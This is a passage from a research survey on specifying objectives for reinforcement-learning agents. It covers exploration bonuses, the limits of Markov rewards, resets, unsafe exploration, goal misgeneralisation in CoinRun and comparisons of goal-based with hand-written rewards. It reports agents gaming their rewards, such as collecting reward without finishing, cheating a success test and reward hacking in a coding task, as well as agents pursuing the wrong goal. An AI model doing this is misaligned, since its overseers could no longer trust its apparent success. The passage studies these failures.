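Other teams reward unusual text or unusual internal states of the model. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on entropy, RND, differences in meaning and the model's hidden representations. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) tested RND on hidden representations and gave the bonus only for correct answers, because a model can otherwise get it by writing novel nonsense. The bonus still slightly lowered maths accuracy in all three models they tried.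 It also pushed scores on general knowledge and other abilities below those of the original model, since the maths reward does not protect them.

They then moved the bonus to a separate model, the explorer. A program filters the explorer's solutions for correctness, length and repetition, and keeps the shortest one for each problem. A second model, the student, learns from up to 500 of these solutions per round and then trains with correctness as its only reward. The full method runs several explorers in parallel and repeats the process for several rounds. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average scores on five maths benchmarks.

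| Training | Correct in one attempt | At least one correct in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Correctness only | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Correctness only, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Novelty bonus added to the reward | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

GowU similarly used novelty to guide the search and the task reward to train the final policy. Punjwani and Goldblum's student may have improved partly because it studied short, correct solutions, rather than because of novelty. But it needed both the filter and its own reinforcement learning. Without either one, it scored slightly below ordinary training on the one benchmark where they tested this.

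Training can also encourage variety without a bonus. Ordinary training gives equal credit to every correct answer, so if seven correct answers use one method and an eighth uses another, the common method gets seven times as much credit. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) redistribute this credit according to how surprising each answer is and how often the model solves the problem. They report that this helps the model solve a wider range of problems when it can make many attempts.

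*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling such methods curiosity, because several of the bonuses measure how unusual the language model's own text is, which tells it nothing new about the world. The early curiosity bonuses of Schmidhuber, a co-author, depended instead on how well an agent could predict its environment. The distinction matters more for an agent that runs experiments than for a model solving a maths problem, where the only outside response is the checker's verdict. The paper gives AutoDiscovery as an example closer to the original idea. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search for finding experiments that change the answer.

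## What do these methods assume about the task?

Methods that replace a hand-written reward usually assume that the agent can observe the outcome, that failure does no damage, that every attempt starts from the same situation, that only the final result counts, and that the agent can reach the goal. The first four assumptions hold when a language model is trained on maths problems, where the answer appears in the text and a wrong answer breaks nothing, but they may all fail for a robot in a kitchen.

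### Success has to show in the state

A goal picture, like a success classifier, can't rule out a mistake that the camera doesn't show. If a robot has to put milk in the fridge and shut the door, it can match a picture of the closed fridge even if it left the milk somewhere else, out of view.

In other tasks, success depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot lays a table for two and the plates must differ in colour, but its state records only which place it is laying. If r₁ is the reward at the first place and r₂ the reward at the second, the two correct settings earn

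r₁(red) + r₂(blue) and r₁(blue) + r₂(red),

while the two wrong ones earn

r₁(red) + r₂(red) and r₁(blue) + r₂(blue).

Each pair contains the same four numbers, so both pairs have the same total. Whatever numbers the designer picks, the two correct settings can't both earn more than the two wrong ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step, not on the history. One of their examples has the same structure as the plates example. They also drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies that the reward had to rank above all others, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no such reward. This limit also applies to hand-written rewards. In the plates example, the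 designer can get around it by adding the colour of the first plate to the state, but has to realise that the colour matters.

### Goals out of reach

If the agent can't reach its goal, every policy spends zero time there, so the objective ranks all policies equally. Abel and colleagues describe a related problem in a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, an agent that walks into the fire is no worse than one that never leaves the start. A hand-written reward can distinguish the two by penalizing the fire.

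An agent given an impossible goal still acts, and what it does depends on the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues' neural network agent kept trying and got stuck. The user may not notice for a long time, because a hard but achievable goal also produces no successes at first.

A goal can also become unreachable during training, for example when a robot knocks the object it needs off the table. Someone then has to put the object back.

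### Practice without resets

Most training assumes that something resets the scene after every attempt. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that on a real robot this takes a person or a scripted routine, and proposes training a second policy to return the robot to the start. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes. If a person reset the scene only every few hours or days, the robot would have to practise for 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets.

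In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how much resets matter for two pretrained robot models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. They trained the models further in a simulator on 16 tasks, such as putting an object on a plate. Each task lasted 80 steps and, unless the scene was reset, started from the state the previous task had left. The table shows success rates when each test started from a fresh scene.

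| Steps between resets | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 0% | 2% |

One cause was the arm's starting pose. The models had learned from demonstrations that typically began in the same pose, so they did badly from others. Returning the arm to that pose between tasks needs no human help, and it raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every 320 steps and by 10 points with resets every 2,560 steps.

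The other cause was that objects drifted across the table until the robot could no longer reach them, after which every attempt earned zero. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that checked for this between tasks and reset the scene when necessary, which raised success from 14% to 64%. Training the robot to move objects back worked no better than periodic resets, because the robot had to learn that skill too and could still lose an object while practising. The program still performed best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets, but on a real robot someone would have to provide the check and carry out the resets.

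Policies trained with fewer resets, one every 320 steps instead of every 80, coped better with unfamiliar layouts and long sequences of tasks.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning without resets often rely on learned undo behaviours, explicit curricula or tasks that prepare the scene for each other. Opening and closing a drawer are one such pair of tasks, but a robot that practises breaking eggs needs a new egg each time.

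### Exploration that does lasting harm

A reset can't repair a broken vase, even if it can put the vase back on its shelf. Some exploration methods still aim to try almost everything. The reward-free algorithm of Jin and colleagues, for example, learns to reach all but the least accessible states. For the robot at the cabinet, those reachable states could include ones where the cabinet has fallen over.

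Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that a very general guarantee of good performance makes danger unavoidable. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that their expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from wherever they are. The guarantee must hold in every environment that a computer could simulate. For the strongest version of it, the argument runs as follows:

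1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action several times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Its experience also fits an environment in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. To be optimal there, it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every further try, so it must keep trying indefinitely.
3. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this is 37% after 100 tries and 0.7% after 500.

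The agent can avoid destruction only if its actions can no longer lead to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no behaviour in the true environment brings almost maximal reward forever. The optimality guarantee does not protect the agent, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as anyone could from inside the trap.

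The result applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, however strange. An agent that starts with beliefs about what is likely, and stops exploring when the risk seems too high, gives up the guarantee but may survive. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

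Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Matching a mentor is a more modest aim than finding the best possible behaviour, and the method assumes that someone can supply a mentor who avoids disasters.

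Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, measured the trade-off between exploration and safety in a grid with lava and slippery ice. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid into the lava and died, because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict its slips. In theory, information gain should fade once an agent knows that an outcome is random, but in practice the agent often treated randomness as something it could still learn. An agent rewarded for empowerment, or control over what happens next, never died but stayed where it started.

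Adding the two rewards together gave the best balance. The agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there. The benefit was smaller for Dreamer, an agent that learned its own representation of the grid from images. In these simulations, lava only ended the attempt, so an agent could die many times and keep learning.

Bastankhah and colleagues kept a single-goal agent out of one room of a maze by giving that room a representation opposite to the goal's. The agent found other routes to the goal in both training and testing, though the result is preliminary and the maze was simple. Because the agent behaves as if rewarded for similarity to the goal, the method works much like a hand-written penalty of −1 per step in the room. Someone therefore has to know beforehand which room is dangerous.

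### What the end state leaves out

A goal state describes only the end result, so an agent may reach it without breaking anything important and still do the task badly.

Suppose a vase stands near the cabinet and a newspaper lies beside it. A goal picture of the whole room gives the robot a reason to keep the vase upright, but also to put the newspaper back exactly where it was. If the goal covers only the drawer, the robot can ignore both. Several examples of success, with the vase always upright and the newspaper in different places, would better show that the vase should stay upright and the newspaper can move. The StarCraft teams of Nimonkar and colleagues had only the goal of reducing enemy health to zero, so a win in which most of the team died satisfied it as well as a win without losses.

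Factors such as energy use, noise and wear don't count either, unless they show in the final state. How the agent does the task doesn't count, except for the time it takes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the agent flicked a block into a bin in one run and gently dropped it there in another. Both runs reached the goal, but the difference would matter with a fragile object such as an egg.

A hand-written reward can include a term for each of these, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Abel and colleagues quote earlier researchers on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

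Continuing duties are also hard to express as a goal. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a robot that learns to clean a messy home from one that has to keep a home clean while it learns. They judge the second by its average reward over its whole life,

lim (1/h) × (expected total reward over h steps), as h grows,

so a dirty floor counts as much next month as today. Discounted occupancy also favours staying at the goal, but it gives little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps has less than 0.01% of the total weight. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, that is everything after the first 100 seconds.

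### A choice about risk that nobody made

A goal state doesn't include an acceptable level of risk, but the discount factor sets one anyway. Suppose a robot can take a 5-step route that succeeds 90% of the time or a 20-step route that always succeeds. If it stays at the goal once it arrives, the routes have these values:

| Discount factor | 5 steps, 90% success | 20 steps, certain success |
|---|---|---|
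| 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.856 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 |
| 0.995 | 0.9 × 0.995⁵ = 0.878 | 0.995²⁰ = 0.905 |

The robot takes the risky route with a discount factor of 0.99 and the safe route with 0.995, switching at about 0.993. A designer might choose between these values only to make training more stable, without considering risk.

Changing how often the robot makes decisions can have the same effect. If it makes twice as many per second, the same routes take 10 and 40 steps. With the discount factor still at 0.995, the risky route is worth 0.856 and the safe one 0.818, so the robot switches to the risky route.

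The calculation also leaves out how bad a failure is. A robot that gets stuck on the short route and one that falls down the stairs both score zero. With a hand-written reward, a penalty of more than about 0.4 for falling at the fifth step would make the safe route better even at 0.99.

### Limits that hand-written rewards share

A penalty can discourage a particular accident, but some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for several common types of task.

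Suppose a robot serves two people, and the designer wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible. One behaviour gives the first person 10 points and the second 0, another does the reverse, and a third gives each person 4, so the designer prefers the third. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, the third behaviour scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so a robot maximising that reward would not choose the third.

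A reward that ignores the history also can't express general caution about risk. A cautious person might prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The first 5 points then add 2.24 to the person's satisfaction, but the next 5 add only 0.93. A reward that ignores the history can't value the first 5 points more than the next 5, because it gives the same amount for the same step however many points the agent already has. The proof covers discount factors of at least 0.5, which includes almost all those in use.

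Another example is the instruction to always remain able to return to the start, whether or not the robot ever does. If the designer knows the building, a reward can penalise every place from which the robot can't return. Those places may differ in another building, where a corridor that was safe in the first might end in a door that locks behind the robot. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward captures such an instruction in all environments. They add that avoiding side effects can naturally be described in the same way, as preserving what remains possible.

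These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the designer only wants one policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. But the designer would need to know that policy already, and training often ends with a policy that isn't the best, so the ranking of the others matters too. Specialised algorithms can handle some of these tasks without reducing them to a single reward.

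| What the designer wants | One goal state | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer ends up open | Yes | Yes |
| Little energy used | No | Yes, with a price for energy |
| Standing still ranks above walking into a fire | No | Yes, with a penalty |
| Plates of different colours | Yes, if the final picture shows both | Only if the state records the first plate |
| The worse-off of two people does as well as possible | No | Generally no |
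| General caution about the total reward | No | No |
| Always able to return to the start | No | Only for a known environment |

### A correct objective and the wrong lesson

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct objective. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it for testing, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

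Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward was for. In their example, the reward correctly described what the designers wanted, so this was not a specification error. But going right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no evidence of which one it was being rewarded for.

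The same could happen with a goal picture or success examples. If only the middle drawer has a red handle throughout training, a robot may learn to pull red handles.

This fault can be hard to see from the score alone. In a 2023 follow-up experiment in *CoinRun*, a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

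More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to know that the coin's position needs to vary.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels. Always going to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best result can leave the mouse with this habit. In two of their three simulated environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about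 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third, 1% was enough.

Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of them. With this method, the mouse learned to find the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels placed it away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version prevents the problem, but the practical versions sometimes failed. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible return. The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels, where a learned judge may be least accurate.

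Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents pursue when training leaves the goal ambiguous. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, retrained many of them to find a different object, and then offered them pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score for each agent was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

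Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. However, in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent relies on can therefore differ between set-ups.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. They tested only one type of network and one algorithm, both in mazes. If the finding holds more widely, correcting an objective and continuing to train the same agent may not fully remove the old goal.

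## How do these methods compare with reward engineering in direct tests?

Suppose a robot trained with a goal picture opens the drawer more often than one trained with a hand-written reward. The picture may deserve the credit, but the robot may also have had a better learning algorithm, or the reward may have been unusually poor. A fair test would meet four conditions:

- Both agents have the same task and learn with the same family of algorithm.
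- The researchers try several plausible rewards and several plausible goals.
- The designers spend equal effort on each.
- The researchers judge the results by a measure that neither agent trains on.

The algorithm is the easiest of these to control. *Support2Sim* (2026) describes a comparison of dense and sparse rewards in which both robots learn with PPO and only the reward differs. Effort is harder to match. Researchers often use a benchmark's dense reward, which *RDA* (2026) treats as a stand-in for expert work, but they can't tell from it how many hours the work took. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) is a better model because it measured both how long people took to design a reward and how far the result fell short of the best possible.

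Which method performs better can also depend on the measure. *DiPLO* (2026) compared two rewards for further training a model that generates robot movements. The first was for following a reference motion, and the second was for approaching the goal and surviving. Both raised the success rate, but the motion reward also gave smaller tracking errors, as expected, since it directly rewards tracking.

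### A contrastive method against hand-written rewards

Most tests of contrastive reinforcement learning use sparse rewards as the comparison. Osman and colleagues compared it with dense rewards on 18 simulated tasks. Their method, CPPO, is a version of PPO, which makes an action more likely if it does better than the policy's average and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Ordinary PPO estimates this advantage from rewards. CPPO calculates it from the learned representations φ and ψ:

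Q(o, a) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

V(o) = Σ π(a | o) Q(o, a)

advantage = Q(o, a) − V(o).

Here o is the observation, g is the goal and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy picks action a. If an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and these actions score −1 and −3, the average is −2. Going left then has an advantage of 1, and going right has an advantage of −1. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, CPPO can't add up the scores of every possible action, so it estimates the average from a sample.

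Osman and colleagues trained ten agents per task with each method, for 80 million steps each. The table describes the default rewards and goals.

| Environment | Tasks | Hand-written reward | Goal | CPPO against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX: battles based on StarCraft | 6 | Half for damage, half for winning | Total enemy health of zero | About equal |
| Connector: agents draw paths that must not overlap | 4 | 1 for connecting, −0.03 per step until then | Distance of zero to the agent's endpoint | Better |
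| Navix: rooms on a grid | 4 | 1 for arriving, −0.01 per step and per wall collision | Target coordinates, or a progress score of 1 | About equal |
| JaxNav: robots steer around obstacles | 1 | Terms for arrival, distance, collisions, near-collisions and time | Distance of zero to the target | Worse |
| JaxGCRL: an arm and a four-legged robot | 3 | Distance to the target, or speed towards it plus posture and effort | Target position | Worse |

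CPPO matched or exceeded PPO on 12 of the 18 tasks, and PPO did better on the other six. Fourteen of the 18 tasks have discrete actions, so PPO must have done better on at least two of those, even though CPPO did at least as well on average in all three discrete environments. The Navix results are also weak evidence about dense rewards, because the reward there is almost sparse and PPO reached the same final performance when Osman and colleagues removed the small penalties.

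CPPO did worse than PPO on average in the two environments with continuous actions. Osman and colleagues suspect that sampling makes the estimate of the average too noisy, but they didn't test this. An earlier contrastive method, built on SAC, scored 0.916 on the JaxGCRL tasks, compared with 0.806 for CPPO, so part of the weakness seems to come from CPPO itself rather than from learning from goals.

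The largest gap in CPPO's favour was on Connector. On a 5 × 5 grid with three agents, both methods won about 91% of episodes. On a 10 × 10 grid with ten agents, CPPO won 46.2% and PPO 39.3%. On a 15 × 15 grid with 23 agents, CPPO won 10.7% and PPO 0.6%.

One might suspect that the reward was wrong and the goal was right. An episode counts as a win only if every agent connects, but the reward can favour a loss. Suppose 22 of the 23 agents connect after 15 steps and the last one never does. The team's total over 225 steps is

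22 × (1 − 0.03 × 15) − 0.03 × 225 = 5.35.

If the agents make room for one another and all connect after 30 steps, the total is only

23 × (1 − 0.03 × 30) = 2.3.

However, the goal has the same fault. It favors each agent reaching its own endpoint quickly, and so scores the loss above the win. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents' occupancies add up to about 18.9 for the loss (22 × 0.99¹⁵) and 17.0 for the win (23 × 0.99³⁰). CPPO's advantage on the largest grid therefore more likely comes from better learning than from a more accurate objective.

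Osman and colleagues also attribute the result to how the two methods learn. PPO's estimates of future reward build on one another, so errors can accumulate over long episodes, and when successes are rare, most of the returns it learns from are similar. The contrastive model only has to identify which states followed an action. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them.

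### Seven rewards and seven goals

Osman and colleagues also tested how much the exact wording of an objective matters. They trained PPO on seven rewards and CPPO on seven goals, using the 10 × 10 Connector grid and a SMAX battle with ten units per team. Each row below lists one reward and one goal, but they aren't matched pairs.

| Game | Reward | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | 1 for connecting, −0.03 per step until then | Agent's distance to its endpoint is zero |
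| Connector | Minus the distance to the endpoint, at every step | Team's average distance is zero |
| Connector | 1 for connecting, otherwise nothing | Fraction of agents connected is one |
| Connector | 1 per agent only when all are connected | Agent's coordinates equal its endpoint's |
| SMAX | Damage to enemies, plus the result of the battle | Total enemy health is zero |
| SMAX | A bonus per kill, plus the result of the battle | Each enemy's health is zero |
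| SMAX | The result of the battle only | Fraction of enemies alive is zero |

In both games, the win rate differed far more between the best and worst rewards than between the best and worst goals. Osman and colleagues conclude that mistakes in specifying a goal hurt performance much less than mistakes in specifying a reward.

The choice of variants weakens this conclusion. The strictest Connector reward is zero until all ten agents are connected, while even the coarsest goal distinguishes three connected agents from four. Some of the spread among rewards may therefore come from exploration failures under correctly specified rewards. A closer match would include a goal with only two values, based on whether all the agents are connected.

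The learning settings may matter too. PPO's settings for both games came from earlier published work, and in Booth and colleagues' gridworld experiments, changing the settings almost completely changed the ranking of the rewards.

Even a fair version of this test would measure only the change in win rate. All three SMAX goals leave out the team's own losses, so comparing them with one another can't reveal that omission. Nimonkar and colleagues point out that earlier StarCraft rewards penalised damage to the team's own units. An objective that responds strongly to a new term is useful to a designer who wants fewer losses.

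Setting the goals also involves decisions that are easy to overlook. An agent in SMAX can't see the whole map, so the designers had to assign a health value to enemies it can't see, and they chose full health. If unseen enemies counted as dead, a team could reach its goal by running away. Nimonkar and colleagues faced the same problem in a game of tag, where the goal is a distance of zero between the prey and the nearest predator. When the prey is out of sight, their program sets the distance to a very large number.

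A goal can be a reward in another form. Nimonkar and colleagues list possible goals for other multi-agent games, and for three of them the goal is to reach the maximum payoff or a very high one, so someone still has to write the payoff rule. In the Navix task with a locked door, CPPO's progress score combines the distance from the key to the door with the distance from the agent to its target. Designers use the same kinds of quantities in dense rewards.

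### Tests that keep the algorithm the same

Liu and colleagues gave one group of agents a single goal and another a dense reward, but the two groups also used different algorithms. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by training every agent with SAC and the same settings. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its fingertip to a target and stay there. They compared three objectives, with 30 runs each:

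- a guiding reward, which subtracts the distance to the target at each step and gives 1 inside it
- a contact reward, which gives 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere
- a minimum-time reward, which gives −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops.

Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and most slowly and erratically with the minimum-time reward. By the end, though, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside it longer. The minimum-time reward has a built-in advantage on speed because it rewards reaching the target quickly, but it has no such advantage on time inside the target, which both of the other rewards directly encourage.

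On the hard version, the minimum-time agents even earned more of the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. The better behaviour therefore scored higher under the guiding reward. The agents trained on that reward missed this behaviour because their search failed, not because the reward was misspecified. The comparison is imperfect because the minimum-time episodes also had a different ending rule and required the arm to stop.

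The minimum-time reward works only if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained policy hits the target predicts well whether training will work, and that the time limit for each attempt strongly affects this number. They aimed for at least ten hits in 20,000 steps, which takes about half an hour to check on a robot that makes ten decisions per second. With suitable time limits, four physical robots learned reaching tasks from camera images within two to three hours.

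A vision-language model's judgements can also compete with a hand-written reward. In *GoalLadder* (2025), agents that learned from such judgements succeeded in about 95% of attempts across several simulated tasks, nearly matching agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. They did clearly better at opening a drawer, where agents trained on the benchmark's reward sometimes reached the drawer but never pulled the handle. *GoalLadder* attributes this to the difficulty of designing rewards. Confirming that would require checking whether standing at the handle earns more reward than opening the drawer. If it doesn't, the agents failed because they didn't explore well enough.

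Another approach keeps the success reward and uses the model only for guidance. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a small vision-language model to pick which of two images is closer to the goal. They convert these choices into a score between 0 and 0.9 for each state, which serves as the potential for reward shaping. Success earns 1, and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. The model's errors can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. In two collections of simulated robot tasks, this guidance helped agents learn from less experience. *DenseReward* (2026) also adds a learned progress score to a simulator's success reward, but without the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It reports results as good as or better than those with the success reward alone.

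Most of these tests count only successes. Luo and colleagues also counted wrong-object failures, using the simulator's measure of completion as a control, and Wong and colleagues counted reward hacking in their coding task. These counts are more informative about specification errors than a success rate is.

### How well do people write goals?

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to write a reward and found that 16 of the rewards didn't encode the task. There appears to be no equivalent study in which people write goals or choose success examples and researchers check these against a known answer.

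The Hungry Thirsty environment would suit such a study. A participant who chose "not hungry" as the goal would reproduce the correct reward exactly, because discounted occupancy gives equal credit for every step without hunger. Choosing "not thirsty" would produce an agent that stays at the water and drinks, as some of the written rewards did, and nobody knows how often people would make that choice.

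*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) is the closest study to a direct test, but it didn't compare goals with rewards. Its 32 participants were asked to program a robot with a sequence of goals, while planning software worked out the actions. In the paper's motivating example, a caregiver wants a robot to deliver lunch. The goal "lunch delivered" leaves out that the resident must be in their room to eat, so the caregiver has to add an earlier goal of alerting the resident. Participants wrote better programs when they could preview the robot's plan.

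Other experiments suggest that people overlook missing conditions. In *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018), 11 people, including six programming beginners, taught a robot to move an object and reviewed the conditions for the action. None pointed out the missing conditions.

Correct behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee a correct specification either. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot inferred a formal rule for setting a table from people who taught it the task. It never set the table wrongly in the tests, but the rule it rated most likely matched the true one for only 14 of 21 participants on one task and 2 of 6 on another.

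Reading the specification may not reveal the mistake. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people read formal rules for a game of capture the flag and judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They could answer yes, no, or that no plan could satisfy the rules, and on average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept faulty rules and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. Experience helps but may not be enough, since *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documents misconceptions among people who use a similar logic.

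### What to check before training

People seem to judge attempts more reliably than they judge formulas, so most of the checks below use examples of behaviour. Some need a short trial run or a trained classifier, but none requires training the final policy.

| Method | What the person supplies | Typical error | How it shows | Check before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Terms, weights and measurements | Partial progress pays more than success | Agent collects reward without finishing | Compare the returns of a good attempt and several bad ones |
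| Success-only reward | A test for success | The test accepts a cheat, or the agent never succeeds | High scores with the task undone, or no score at all | Try to cheat the test; count an untrained policy's successes |
| Curiosity bonus | A measure of novelty and its weight | Noise counts as novelty | Agent keeps returning to something random | Feed the bonus random observations and see whether it fades |
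| Exploration before the task | A reward for stored states, added later | The later reward is wrong, or the model fits it badly | Agent competently does the wrong thing | Check that the fitted reward is highest at the goal |
| Goal state | A picture or target values | The goal omits something important or includes something irrelevant | Agent reaches the goal but does damage, or copies useless details | List bad outcomes that match the goal and good ones that don't |
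| Success examples | Images of success, sometimes of failure | All the examples share an accidental feature | Agent reproduces that feature | Test the classifier on near-misses and varied successes |
| Visual reward model | An instruction, a camera view and a choice of model | The right action on the wrong object scores well | Successes and wrong-object failures rise together | Label a few hundred attempts and compare scores by type of failure |
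| Language model's own confidence | Questions without answers | A common wrong answer earns the reward | Reward rises while accuracy falls | Check the most common answers on a sample with known answers |

A designer can also check how well a hand-written reward's ranking of attempts agrees with a person's, as Muslimani and colleagues did in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). People tuned the weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, and several of the tuned rewards produced agents that never landed on the pad. An expert had provided the human ranking by judging 148 pairs of video clips. In some pairs both landings succeeded and the expert preferred the faster one, so the comparison can also detect a reward that gives credit for success but doesn't account for how the agent achieves it.
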